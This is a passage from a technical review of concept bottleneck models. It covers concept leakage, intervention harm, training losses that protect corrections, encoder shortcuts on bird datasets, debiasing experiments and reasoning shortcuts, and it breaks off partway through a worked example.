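Havasi and colleagues gave two reasons why concept probabilities predict labels better than true concept values do. The usual model has an insufficient set of concepts, and its concept predictor is not expressive enough. To illustrate the second problem, suppose a bird is photographed from behind, and the species it could belong to have either a hooked yellow beak or a straight grey one, with equal probability. An encoder that predicts each concept separately returns 0.5 for "hooked" and 0.5 for "yellow", which doesn't capture that the two go together. Rounding could then produce a hooked grey beak, which none of the candidate species has.

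Their solution is to predict hard concepts one after another, so that each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

p(c₁, …, c_k | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

If the model predicts "hooked", it then also predicts "yellow". When a person corrects one concept, the model revises the others to match by sampling. Predicting the concepts one after another is slow, so Vandenhirtz and colleagues later replaced this method with a single joint distribution over all the concepts.

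Better concept prediction cannot supply information that the concepts lack. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes side channels as the usual response to this limit, and Havasi and colleagues added one made of hard values. Their side channel improves accuracy, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that it sacrifices interpretability and the ability to intervene. The label predictor still depends on the missing information, which now reaches it through the side channel instead of the concept values.

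### A penalty on extra information

Almudévar and colleagues leave the concept values soft and add a penalty on any information those values carry beyond the concept. The penalty limits I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that concept j's representation Zⱼ carries about the input X once the true concept Cⱼ is known.

In practice, the encoder computes a score for each concept and adds random noise with a variance of 1. A target score depends only on the concept's true value, +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The penalty is proportional to the squared distance between score and target:

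penalty = (γ/2) Σⱼ (scoreⱼ − targetⱼ)²

where γ sets its strength. All pictures with black wings are pulled towards the same score, so little room remains for a difference between species. An encoder that wanted to separate two kinds of black-winged bird 98% of the time despite the noise would have to place their scores about 4 apart, at 1 and 5. Each picture would then incur a penalty of 2γ. By comparison, the encoder in the a-and-b example increased its average concept loss by only 0.026.

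The targets also make interventions well defined. In an ordinary model that passes on raw scores, a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so developers substitute a high value, typically the 95th percentile of the scores. With the penalty, a correction sets the score to 3, close to the score the encoder would give any picture with that concept.

Almudévar and colleagues measured how much information their models retained about factors deliberately left out of the concept set. They fitted one classifier to predict each omitted factor from the true concepts and another to predict it from the concepts and the representation together, then reported the reduction in uncertainty as a percentage. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects whose shape is the label. The other datasets are CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), the bird photographs and AwA2 (photographs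 of animals).

| Dataset | Standard model: accuracy / leakage | Autoregressive hard model: accuracy | Weak penalty: accuracy / leakage | Strong penalty: accuracy / leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% / 28.1% | 24.2% | 92.7% / 10.7% | 24.9% / 0.0% |
| Shapes3D | 100% / 18.1% | 29.7% | 100% / 2.5% | 30.1% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% / 18.5% | 68.9% | 72.4% / 18.0% | 70.5% / 17.6% |
| Birds | 77.6% / 3.8% | 75.5% | 78.3% / 3.4% | 73.5% / 2.4% |
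| AwA2 | 91.1% / 1.4% | 89.9% | 90.6% / 1.0% | 88.7% / 0.7% |

How much accuracy a model loses when leakage is removed depends mostly on what the concepts leave out. In the first two datasets, the concepts contain little information about an object's shape, and both the model with the strong penalty and the hard model lose around 70 percentage points or more. The concepts for the bird and animal photographs are more informative, and the loss is between one and four points. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a loss shows that the predictions rely less on information outside the concepts, so they don't consider it a defect.

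The leakage measure tests only for information about the omitted factors, so it can miss leaked information about the label itself. With the weak penalty, the Shapes3D model retained only 2.5% of the information about the omitted factors yet still identified every shape. The concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy, so the model must have leaked a great deal of information about the label. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty barely reduced measured leakage, and accuracy still fell by about three points. The researchers acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied images.

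Their models benefited most from interventions at weak and medium strength, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. They suggest adding another component to hold the missing task information, so that the others can represent only their concepts. This would again be a side channel, but its purpose would be to keep leaked information out of the parts that people correct.

### The case for benign leakage

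Espinosa Zarlenga uses that separation to defend leakage. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the concepts cannot be accurate. User studies suggest that even people who want interpretability put accuracy first. Models that take their concepts from a language model still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He concludes that a practical concept-based model must let some task information bypass the concepts, and that researchers should control where that information goes.

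He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They assume that the representation of concept i splits into C̄ᵢ, the component that an intervention changes, and Rᵢ, a residual that the intervention leaves alone. With R for all the residuals together, the conditions are:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i means all the concepts except i. Sufficiency requires the residuals to hold all the label information that the input contains and the concepts lack. Localisation requires the information that a concept itself provides about the label to sit in the component that an intervention changes.

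The original a-and-b encoder fails because it stores both a and the sign of b in a single value, so an intervention replaces both and leaves no residual. If the encoder instead returned the true values of a and b as two separate numbers, a person could correct a without changing b, and accuracy would stay at 100%. This arrangement satisfies sufficiency exactly, with half a bit on each side, but satisfies localisation only loosely. The localisation formula compares the information a provides about the label when b is already known, which is 0.5 bits, with the information it provides when b is not known, which is 0.311 bits. Localisation is therefore better read as a description of the aim than as an exact test.

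Some existing designs already protect leaked information in this way. In a concept embedding model, an intervention selects either the vector for "present" or the one for "absent". Both vectors depend on the picture, so any other information in the selected vector remains after the correction.

### Training with all the concepts corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss to training. It measures the model's error after every annotated concept has its true value:

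L_int = average of L_Y(f(representation with all concepts corrected), y)

He proves that minimising this loss amounts to maximising sufficiency, on the assumption that interventions are already localised. The argument is short. After full correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts C and the residual R. With the usual classification loss, the best label predictor can reduce its average loss to the remaining uncertainty about the label,

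H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The term H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so the loss can fall only if I(Y; R | C) rises. In the a-and-b case, H(Y | C) is half a bit. The single-value encoder cannot reduce its loss below half a bit because full correction leaves it no residual. The encoder with a separate number for b can reach zero loss.

This proof does not explain localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that simplicity bias causes it, because using the corrected value a model receives is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network on the bird photographs with no loss for predicting concepts, but during training he set 22 of its internal units to the true values of 22 attributes and computed L_int. The network learned to use corrections to these units well. Without corrections, the units also predicted their attributes,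 with an average AUC of 80.8%. The network received the annotations through the corrections, so the result does not show that it discovered the concepts by itself.

His main test uses an incomplete version of the bird task, with 7 of the 28 attribute groups chosen at random (22 attributes). The leaky model has a side channel of 500 unlabelled values and trains with L_int. The comparison model has no side channel and uses independent training, so it should leak very little.

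| | Leaky model with L_int | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The leaky model gained more from interventions too, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 attributes corrected. Without L_int, a model with the same large side channel hardly benefited from corrections. When Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiment with all 112 attributes, every leaky design he tested improved with corrections, though some improved only slightly. Leakage seems to harm interventions most when the concepts are incomplete and training never includes a corrected concept.

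To address the interpretability objection, he compared the concept weights in the two label predictors, listing the five largest in each for every species. The two lists shared 4.31 entries on average, almost as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points (4.45). For a leaky model trained without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. This comparison was demanding in one respect, because the leaky model had 522 values and its largest weights could have fallen on the unlabelled ones.

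The overlap shows that the leaky model ranks the named concepts much as the independent one does, but not that these concepts determine most of its answers. Five hundred small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and a weight's effect also depends on the size of the value it multiplies. The 26-point gap in accuracy has to come from information outside the 22 attributes. A user can trust the displayed concepts as part of the explanation, and Espinosa Zarlenga claims only this much when he defends partial explanations as useful.

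He found similar benefits for interventions on four further tasks, but also found limits to L_int. On a version of AwA2 with only 9 of the 85 attributes, jointly trained soft models without a side channel became more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy fell as he corrected their concepts. This is the a-and-b failure in a real dataset, because L_int cannot protect information that the intervention overwrites.

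### Why the two conditions are not enough

In a later paper, Verghese and colleagues proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to satisfying both conditions and still show intervention harm. They did so by constructing a small example in which the side channel encodes the missing information in an awkward way.

Suppose the known concept C and a hidden factor U are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and the label is Y = C + 10U. The encoder gets C wrong 5% of the time. The side channel stores 1 if U differs from the encoder's predicted value of C, and 0 if they match. The label predictor can therefore always recover U by comparing the side channel with the predicted concept.

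Take an input with C = 1 and U = 1, so that the label is 11, and suppose the encoder wrongly returns 0 for the concept. The hidden factor U differs from this prediction, so the side channel holds 1. The label predictor correctly recovers U = 1 and outputs 10, which is off by 1. A person then corrects the concept to 1, but the side channel still holds 1, which indicates that U differs from the concept. The label predictor therefore takes U to be 0 and outputs 1, which is off by 10. Over all inputs, correcting the concept increases the average squared error from 0.05 to 5.

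For an encoder that errs with probability p and a hidden factor with weight b instead of 10, the harm is

η = (b² − 1)p

Localisation holds exactly in this example. Sufficiency falls short by the uncertainty about whether the encoder made an error, which is 0.29 bits when p is 5%. Reducing p can make this shortfall arbitrarily small, but increasing b can still make the harm arbitrarily large.

The theorem covers only approximate sufficiency, although the researchers write in the accompanying discussion as if exact sufficiency could hold. In their construction, exact sufficiency would require an encoder that never errs, which would leave nothing to correct. The harm is also "as large as one likes" only as squared error in the label's own units. A larger b spreads out the labels too, and the harm in this example always stays below 4p as a share of the label's variance. Training with L_int would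 strongly discourage such a model, because a side channel that stored U itself would reduce that loss to zero.

The theorem also does not contradict the earlier paper as directly as it may seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga called benign leakage a necessary condition for a model that is both accurate and useful to correct. He explicitly said that no property of the representation alone could be sufficient, because the outcome also depends on how the label predictor uses it. Verghese and colleagues present the two conditions as a proposed guarantee against harm and then refute the guarantee. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote their paper, so the theorem is best understood as refining his position with a concrete case of a label predictor that misuses a nearly sufficient representation.

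### Correcting only some concepts

The practical contribution of Verghese and colleagues concerns partial corrections. A model may have hundreds of concepts, but a user will check only a few. L_int measures the loss only after all the concepts are correct, so it does not directly constrain the model when only some are correct. Even when the concept set is complete, correcting one concept while related ones remain wrong can also give the label predictor a combination of values that did not occur in training.

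They add a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. If ℓ_S is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, the new term is

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_{S ∪ {i}} − ℓ_S)

where i is one further concept. If every such correction left the average loss the same or lower, no sequence of corrections could do harm on average. Checking every possible set is impossible with many concepts, so training samples a few corrections at each step, some early in a sequence and some late. The new loss cannot change the encoder's concept predictions, since a model could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its concepts less accurate. It adjusts only the side channel and the label predictor.

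Verghese and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with five known concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones. Five concepts can be corrected in only 120 orders, so they tested them all. Without either additional loss, L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Harm after full correction grew as the label depended more on the hidden concepts. L_int removed this harm on average, but some harm after partial correction remained. L_mono greatly reduced harm after partial correction but was less effective at reducing harm after full correction.

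They then drew 80 sets of 50 attributes from the 312 in the original bird dataset and, for each set, trained three models with side channels. Every model followed the same 512 random orders of correction. The average endpoint harm was 0.0198 without the additional losses and −0.0019 with L_int, so full correction helped slightly with L_int. However, 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful state. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4% and the average worst partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

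More than half of the orders therefore remained harmful by the researchers' criterion, but that criterion is extremely strict, since any increase in average loss above 0.00000001 counts as harm. The increases were small. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right species, so a harm of 0.0054 corresponds to a typical reduction in that probability of about half a percent, and 0.0004 to a reduction of about 0.04%. For these models, L_int had already removed most of the practical problem, and L_mono removed most of the rest.

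Adding the losses did not reduce species accuracy, which was 77.94% without them, 78.21% with L_int and 78.11% with both. The concept predictions became slightly less accurate, as their mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with L_int and to 0.146 with both.

All these harms are averages over the test photographs, so a sequence of corrections that counts as safe can still turn a right answer into a wrong one for a particular bird. The corrections were also made in random order, in both training and testing. A birdwatcher would start with whatever looks wrong or matters most for the identification, and Verghese and colleagues leave the effect of choosing corrections this way to future work.

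## Do concept-based models also learn ordinary shortcuts?

Concept-based models can learn ordinary shortcuts in two places, whether or not they leak. The concept encoder may recognise a concept from the wrong feature, for example by predicting the colour of a bird's tail from the colour of its head. The label predictor may rely on a concept that the encoder detects correctly but is irrelevant to the task, such as "lake" when the task is to recognise waterbirds. A shortcut in the label predictor is easier to notice because the irrelevant concept appears by name in the explanation, whereas the explanation still looks sensible when the shortcut is in the encoder.

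### Where the encoder gets its information

The usual version of the bird dataset makes encoder shortcuts easy to learn. The original annotations are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the annotation "black wings", every crow got it. All training pictures of a species therefore have the same 112 concept values, and any feature that identifies the species predicts all of them. An encoder that recognises a crow by its beak can predict black wings without using the wing pixels. Koh and colleagues noted that such an encoder could still have high concept accuracy if the test data had the same correlations.

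Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this problem with saliency maps, which show how much each pixel affects a concept's predicted value. For "wing pattern", the map covered the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods they tried highlighted the legs. Independently trained models had the same problem as jointly trained ones, so training the encoder on the species label cannot be the only cause. But the researchers also suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to concept bottleneck models.

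Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the test with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that revealed the source tags on the horse pictures. They too found relevance spread over the whole bird. In pictures 299 pixels wide, the most relevant pixel in each map was on average around 100 pixels from the annotated position of the bird part. A pixel chosen at random would be at least 114 pixels away on average, wherever the part was, so the maps did little better than chance. However, the distance for the same model was about a third greater with integrated gradients, one of the methods that Margeloiu and colleagues had used, so some of the distance comes from the saliency method.

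Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) later tested the same method on a simpler problem in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* They made pictures of three playing cards, where the concepts were the individual cards and the label was the rank of the hand in three-card poker. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card. When the researchers used only six fixed hands, most relevance maps no longer highlighted the right card. The two and four of hearts, for example, only appeared in the same hand, so the model could predict both from either one. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference.

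The method can therefore find the right region when a model can learn it from the training data. This makes the bird maps more credible evidence of a real problem, though they are still a poor measure of how large the problem is.

### Changing the rest of the picture

Altering the input gives more direct evidence than a map. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines it, such as the pixels that show the tail for "tail colour". The paper then tests whether changes outside this region alter the concept's predicted value.

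Their most severe test searches for the worst possible change. If gⱼ(x) is the predicted value of concept j for input x, the score is

average over concepts j of max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|

where x′ can be any input that matches x inside the local region of j. A score of 0 means that nothing outside the region matters, and a score of 1 means that changes there can completely reverse the prediction. Raman and colleagues call this measure "locality leakage", but it does not measure concept leakage.

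A milder test covers part of the picture with a black patch. If an encoder uses the right region for a concept, the concept's predicted value should change a lot when the patch covers that region and hardly at all when it covers a different one. Raman and colleagues used artificial pictures of triangles and squares, the bird photographs, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts were objects. The table gives the average change in a concept's predicted value for the two masking tests.

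| Data and model | Worst-case score | Concept's own region masked | Another concept's region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, concept bottleneck model | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, concept embedding model | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes, ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds, concept bottleneck model | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Scenes, concept bottleneck model | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On the artificial pictures, the bottleneck model gets the worst possible score on the first test but does well on the masking test. It normally uses the right shape, but a deliberately constructed change elsewhere in the picture can fool it. Image networks are generally vulnerable to such changes, so its score on the first test is weak evidence of a shortcut. The shapes in these pictures were also independent of one another, so there was no correlation between them that the model could have learned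 as a shortcut.

Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embedding models and ProbCBM could help because their worst-case scores are lower. The masking results for the artificial pictures are evidence against this, since covering an unrelated shape changed these models' predictions almost as much as covering the relevant one.

In the bird experiments, covering a part of the bird changed the prediction about that part barely more than covering a different part did. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour when the tail was covered, and Raman and colleagues conclude that it inferred the colour from the head and body. The finding doesn't depend on saliency maps, and it held when they filled the patches with an average colour instead of black.

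They distinguish respecting locality, which concerns explanation, from avoiding spurious correlations, which concerns generalisation. An encoder that infers tail colour from the head does neither. It is right about ordinary birds but will be wrong about a bird whose tail does not match the rest of its body in the usual way.

### Correlated concepts

Correlations between concepts allow this kind of inference. Raman and colleagues give a theorem about an encoder that already knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict one more. Suppose that there are s informative values among the known concepts, that each value occurs with probability at least β, and that each one predicts the unknown concept with an error rate of at most α. The theorem states that some encoder can predict the unknown concept from the known ones alone with

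error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

With α at 5%, β at 50% and s at 5, the bound is about 8%. The formula assumes that the informative values are independent chances to find a clue, but the theorem does not state this assumption. Without it the bound can fail, because ten concepts that always agree provide no more information than one. The underlying idea is still sound, since an encoder can accurately predict a concept that the other concepts nearly determine without using that concept's region of the picture.

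The obvious remedy is to train on more varied combinations of concepts. Raman and colleagues varied the share of concept combinations included in the training data. They compared pictures that had the same value for one concept but differed in others, and recorded the largest difference in the model's predictions for the shared concept. On all three datasets, this difference shrank as the training data became more varied.

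Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher reported in 2023 that concept bottleneck models have trouble recognising attributes when concepts are highly correlated. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that breaks such correlations. It contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 species, with one attribute changed in each picture, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

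Image generators tend to ignore such requests and produce a normal blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the altered species and one of a bird that was easier to generate with the new attribute. They made the two develop together at first, then let them diverge. A separate model checked the results, the researchers kept at most the best tenth for each combination, and human annotators checked samples. In a later test, people identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time and correctly rejected the old one 96.8% of the time.

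| Model | Concept labels in training | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute | Concept accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | one set per species | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Joint | one set per species | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Independent | separate for each picture | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| Joint | separate for each picture | 27.1% | 32.9% | 83.4% |
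| Concept embedding model | one set per species | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| Separate network for each concept | one set per species | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detected the new attribute less than 50% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. But a model can score below 50% without a shortcut if it usually answers "absent", since most attributes are absent from most birds. The separate networks, which Bader and colleagues included because they share no weights between concepts, answered "absent" almost every time, so their low score is little evidence of which features they used.

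Caution cannot explain the first two rows, because these models reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one. Bader and colleagues infer that the models recognise the species and then reproduce its usual list of concepts. This is the most plausible explanation, although some errors may arise because the pictures are artificial. Labelling each picture separately considerably reduced reports of the missing attribute, as the playing-card results would suggest, but did not improve detection of the visible one.

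Large image–text models, which many designs use to avoid human annotation, had a milder form of the same problem. Bader and colleagues asked the models to choose one attribute from each group, or none. The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for random guessing and 92.4% for people. The models chose the old attribute 18% to 27% of the time, at least twice as often as chance.

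### Shortcuts that the bottleneck blocks

A label predictor that receives only named concepts cannot use the background directly unless one of the concepts describes it. Koh and colleagues tested whether this protects a model when backgrounds change. To make the TravelingBirds dataset, they cut birds out of their photographs and gave each of the 200 species its own type of background, such as a forest path. In the test pictures, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species, so a cuckoo shown on a forest path in training might appear in a coffee shop.

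The ordinary network named the wrong species in 62.7% of the test pictures, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottleneck models and 49.6% for the sequential one. On the original photographs, the ordinary network had been the most accurate of the four. Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to species sharing concepts. In training, each species always appears against the same type of background, but many species have black wings, so "black wings" appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it well.

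The protection was only partial. The encoders got about 7% of concept values wrong on TravelingBirds (roughly eight per picture), compared with about 3% on the original photographs (roughly four). The comparison is rough, since birds pasted onto new backgrounds may be harder to recognise even without a shortcut. But the independent model's label predictor had trained only on true concept values, so it could not have learned to use the background, and any effect of the background on that model must have come through the encoder.

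Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and test data. It would be smaller if the concepts correlated with the background as strongly as the label did. If a concept appears in only one species, the encoder can learn the same shortcut for that concept that an ordinary network can learn for the species label.

### Removing an unwanted concept

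When a concept set does include the background, the label predictor can use it directly. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) studied two models that find their concepts without human annotation. PIP-Net represents concepts by typical image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses short phrases and scores each picture against them with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. On Waterbirds, a Post-hoc CBM had "beach" and "lake" among its five most important concepts for "waterbird".

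One possible solution is to delete these concepts. Six people inspected the concepts of each model and marked those that looked irrelevant to the task. Enouen and Galhotra then compared several ways of using this feedback. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Remove the marked concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
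| Remove, then retrain as usual | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Remove, then retrain with reweighted examples | 74.2% | 55.6% |
| Remove, then retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why removal alone is not enough. The remaining concepts may still carry some information about the deleted ones, so the model can still use the background indirectly. The model may also have relied on the background so heavily that it never learned to use the bird's own features well. They think the second reason explains the large drop for Post-hoc CBM, which had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net.

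Ordinary retraining doesn't remove the cause of the shortcut, because the background still predicts the label in the training data. After users deleted the background concepts from a Post-hoc CBM, retraining gave large weights to "water" and "bamboo", which had not been among the model's most important concepts before. After retraining with CBDebug, the researchers' own method, the most important concepts were all bird features, such as "duck-like body".

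CBDebug uses the deleted concepts to rebalance the data:

1. It records how strongly each training picture activates the deleted concepts. These scores replace the human background labels that methods such as group DRO require.
2. It trains a classifier to distinguish the real pairings of scores and labels from randomly shuffled ones. If η is the estimated probability that a pairing comes from the shuffled set, the picture gets a weight of η/(1 − η).
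3. It alters pictures with low weights by mixing in images of the deleted concepts, while leaving their labels unchanged.

If the scores identified the Waterbirds backgrounds perfectly, a waterbird on land would get a weight of about 15 and one over water about 0.27. Background and label would then be independent in the weighted data.

The results support retraining on rebalanced data, but they don't show how much CBDebug adds to simple reweighting. For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the standard deviation was about 16 percentage points for both methods, so the small advantage of reweighting alone is weak evidence that it works better. When a language model replaced the human users, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The method also assumes that a concept is irrelevant to the whole task, so it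 cannot handle a concept that is a core feature for some classes and spurious for others.

### Gender in a concept bottleneck

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bottleneck can hide a person's gender from the label predictor. The model had to recognise which of 200 activities a photograph shows. Their version of the ImSitu dataset contains 20,792 photographs. On average, 61.5% of the photographs of an activity show the more common gender for that activity, so a model can improve its guesses by using gender.

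The study measured bias amplification, the extra gender information in the model's predicted activities. This is how much better one can guess a person's gender from those predictions than from the true activities, after adding enough random errors to the true activities to match the model's performance.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier on CLIP's image features | 44.10% | 8.68% |
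| Concept bottleneck model | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Bottleneck with only the largest concept scores | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| The same, with adversarial debiasing | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The ordinary bottleneck barely helped, even though most of its concepts were objects and places. To find the concepts most associated with gender, Tong and colleagues trained the model to predict gender instead of the activity. The most predictive ones included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal".

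Removing biased concepts and retraining did not reduce the bias, contrary to what Tong and colleagues expected. As with Post-hoc CBM, ordinary retraining let the model obtain the same information in other ways. Without retraining, setting the scores of the 50 most gendered concepts to zero at test time reduced bias amplification by 0.5 percentage points and accuracy by about 0.6 points.

They suggest that these routes are concept leakage. The concept scores are soft, and many small ones together can affect the answer. For one picture of frying, the model was right when it used all 332 contributing concepts but answered "cooking" when limited to the 25 with the largest contributions. This suggests leakage, but many of the remaining concepts could correlate with gender even if their scores were perfectly accurate. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the gender information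 in the scores with that in the true concept values, and the dataset does not provide the true values.

The methods in the last two rows of the table worked better. Keeping only a picture's largest concept scores removes many of the small ones that can jointly encode gender. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess gender from the first model's output, and trains the first model to make those guesses fail. On the ordinary classifier, adversarial debiasing gave a bias amplification of 7.21% at an accuracy of 42.83%, so the filtered bottleneck also contributed to the improvement.

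### Right labels from wrong concepts

An encoder can also learn the wrong concepts when the data contains no spurious correlation at all. Suppose that the label is "exactly one of two concepts holds", that the model applies this rule to its concept values, and that the training data has labels but no concept annotations. A model that inverts both concepts gets every label right and every concept wrong:

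| True concepts | True label | Inverted concepts | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | both | no |
| first only | yes | second only | yes |
| second only | yes | first only | yes |
| both | no | neither | no |

Marconato and colleagues analysed such solutions in 2023 under the name "reasoning shortcuts". These shortcuts are a particular concern for neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network recognises concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into a label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* notes that a model trained on labels alone can learn concepts that differ radically from the true ones.

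Later work treats the problem as one of identifiability, meaning whether the true concepts are the only solution that fits the training signal. For a small task, the solutions can be counted. If the encoder can assign any pair of values to each of the four combinations of true concepts, two of the four possible pairs give the right label in each case. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 encoders with perfect label accuracy, and only one has the right concepts. If each predicted concept can depend only on its own true concept, two encoders remain, one that gets both concepts right and one that flips both.

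Concept labels can rule out the wrong solutions. In the restricted case, annotating one concept in one example is enough to exclude the inverted encoder. In the unrestricted case, each combination needs an annotated example, but annotating one of the two concepts is enough because the task label then determines the other. This count assumes that the encoder treats all inputs with the same true concepts alike, so a real network would need more examples. A standard concept bottleneck model has annotations for every training example, and inverting the concepts would make its concept loss very large. Reasoning shortcuts are therefore mainly a risk when concept labels are scarce or absent.

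Another task can also help if its label changes under the wrong solution. Adding "both concepts hold" as a second label excludes inversion, because an inverted model would answer "yes" when neither holds. Four of the 16 unrestricted encoders would still fit both labels, including one that swaps the two concepts. No rule that treats the concepts alike can exclude a swap. For example, if a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a model that mistakes each for the other will still stop whenever it should. Using "the first concept holds" as the second label instead would exclude all 15 wrong encoders.

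These results depend on the rules being fixed. If the model also learns its label predictor, the predictor can compensate for inverted concepts by learning "neither value is 1" instead of "both values are 1". Even a linear label predictor can do this by reversing the signs of its weights and adjusting its constant term. No number of added tasks then rules out inversion unless something else ties the concept values to their names.

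An inverted concept involves no concept leakage, because swapping 0 and 1 doesn't change how much information it carries about any other quantity. But it can still cause severe intervention harm. If a person corrects only the first concept in the inverted model, the second is still wrong, so the rule gives the wrong label for every input and accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. Correcting the second concept as well brings accuracy back to 100%.

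This resembles the general problem in machine learning that many different functions can fit the same training data. The star-and-moon network, for example, could have used shape or location, and testing it on a star in a new position would show which. But the inverted model gives the same label as the correct one for every possible input, and differs only in the values it computes between input and label. Comparing their labels on new inputs therefore can't distinguish them.

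That difference would not matter in an ordinary network, because nobody has specified what its internal values should mean. It becomes an error when someone names a value and relies on that name to understand a prediction, correct it or reuse the concept elsewhere. For instance, if a developer gave the inverted encoder the rule "both concepts hold", the new model would be wrong whenever both concepts held or neither did.

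## Is concept leakage a form of shortcut learning?

An inverted concept causes trouble only because someone has named the value and relies on the name. Concept leakage also depends on names, but a network can learn a shortcut without anyone having named anything inside it. This difference matters for whether leakage is a kind of shortcut learning, which researchers dispute but have mostly addressed in a sentence or two.

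### Three positions

Makonnen and colleagues state that leakage is an instance of shortcut learning, but give no argument for it. In their conclusion, they expect a smaller λ to increase leakage because it shifts training towards accuracy on the label, which could encourage shortcut learning. In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 artificial examples, their estimate of leakage did rise as λ fell.

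However, their artificial data fit the claim poorly. They generate each label from the true concepts and some additional input features, and these additional features leak. Because the leaked features help determine the label, they are core features. A model that used them would keep working in new settings as long as the labelling rule stayed the same and the encoder could still extract them. Their leakage measure, I(Y; Ĉ | C), does not distinguish core from spurious information.

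Verghese and colleagues write that leakage can "intuitively" be seen as a form of shortcut learning, in which a model uses a concept differently from a human expert. They identify a shortcut by this disagreement with an expert, not by failure on new data. They later suggest a more specific link between leakage and shortcut learning. If correcting concepts makes predictions worse, the label predictor may have learned to depend on how predicted concepts and side-channel information occur together in training, including the encoder's mistakes.

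Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may facilitate shortcut learning, but regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. He argues that conflating the two obscures where shortcuts come from and disconnects research on them from existing work on robustness, such as group DRO. He asks researchers to separate questions specific to concept-based models from general failures of statistical learning.

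A later paper he co-wrote with Verghese and others is compatible with this if leakage resembles shortcut learning in some ways but has a different cause.

### Four versions of one model

The a-and-b example can show whether either failure implies the other. As before, a and b are each present in half of the inputs, independently, and the label is "a and b". Suppose that the inputs are photographs, and that a feature of the background matches b in 95% of them, whether or not a is present. Four models then differ in what they use besides a:

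1. This is the original leaky model. The annotations cover only a, and the encoder stores b in the value for a, returning 0.9 for a alone and 1.0 for a with b.
2. The annotations again cover only a, but the encoder stores the background feature in the value for a instead of b.
3. The annotations cover a and the background feature. The encoder returns the true value of each, and the label predictor answers "yes" when both are present.
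4. The annotations cover a and b. The encoder returns the true value of each, and the label predictor answers "yes" when both are present.

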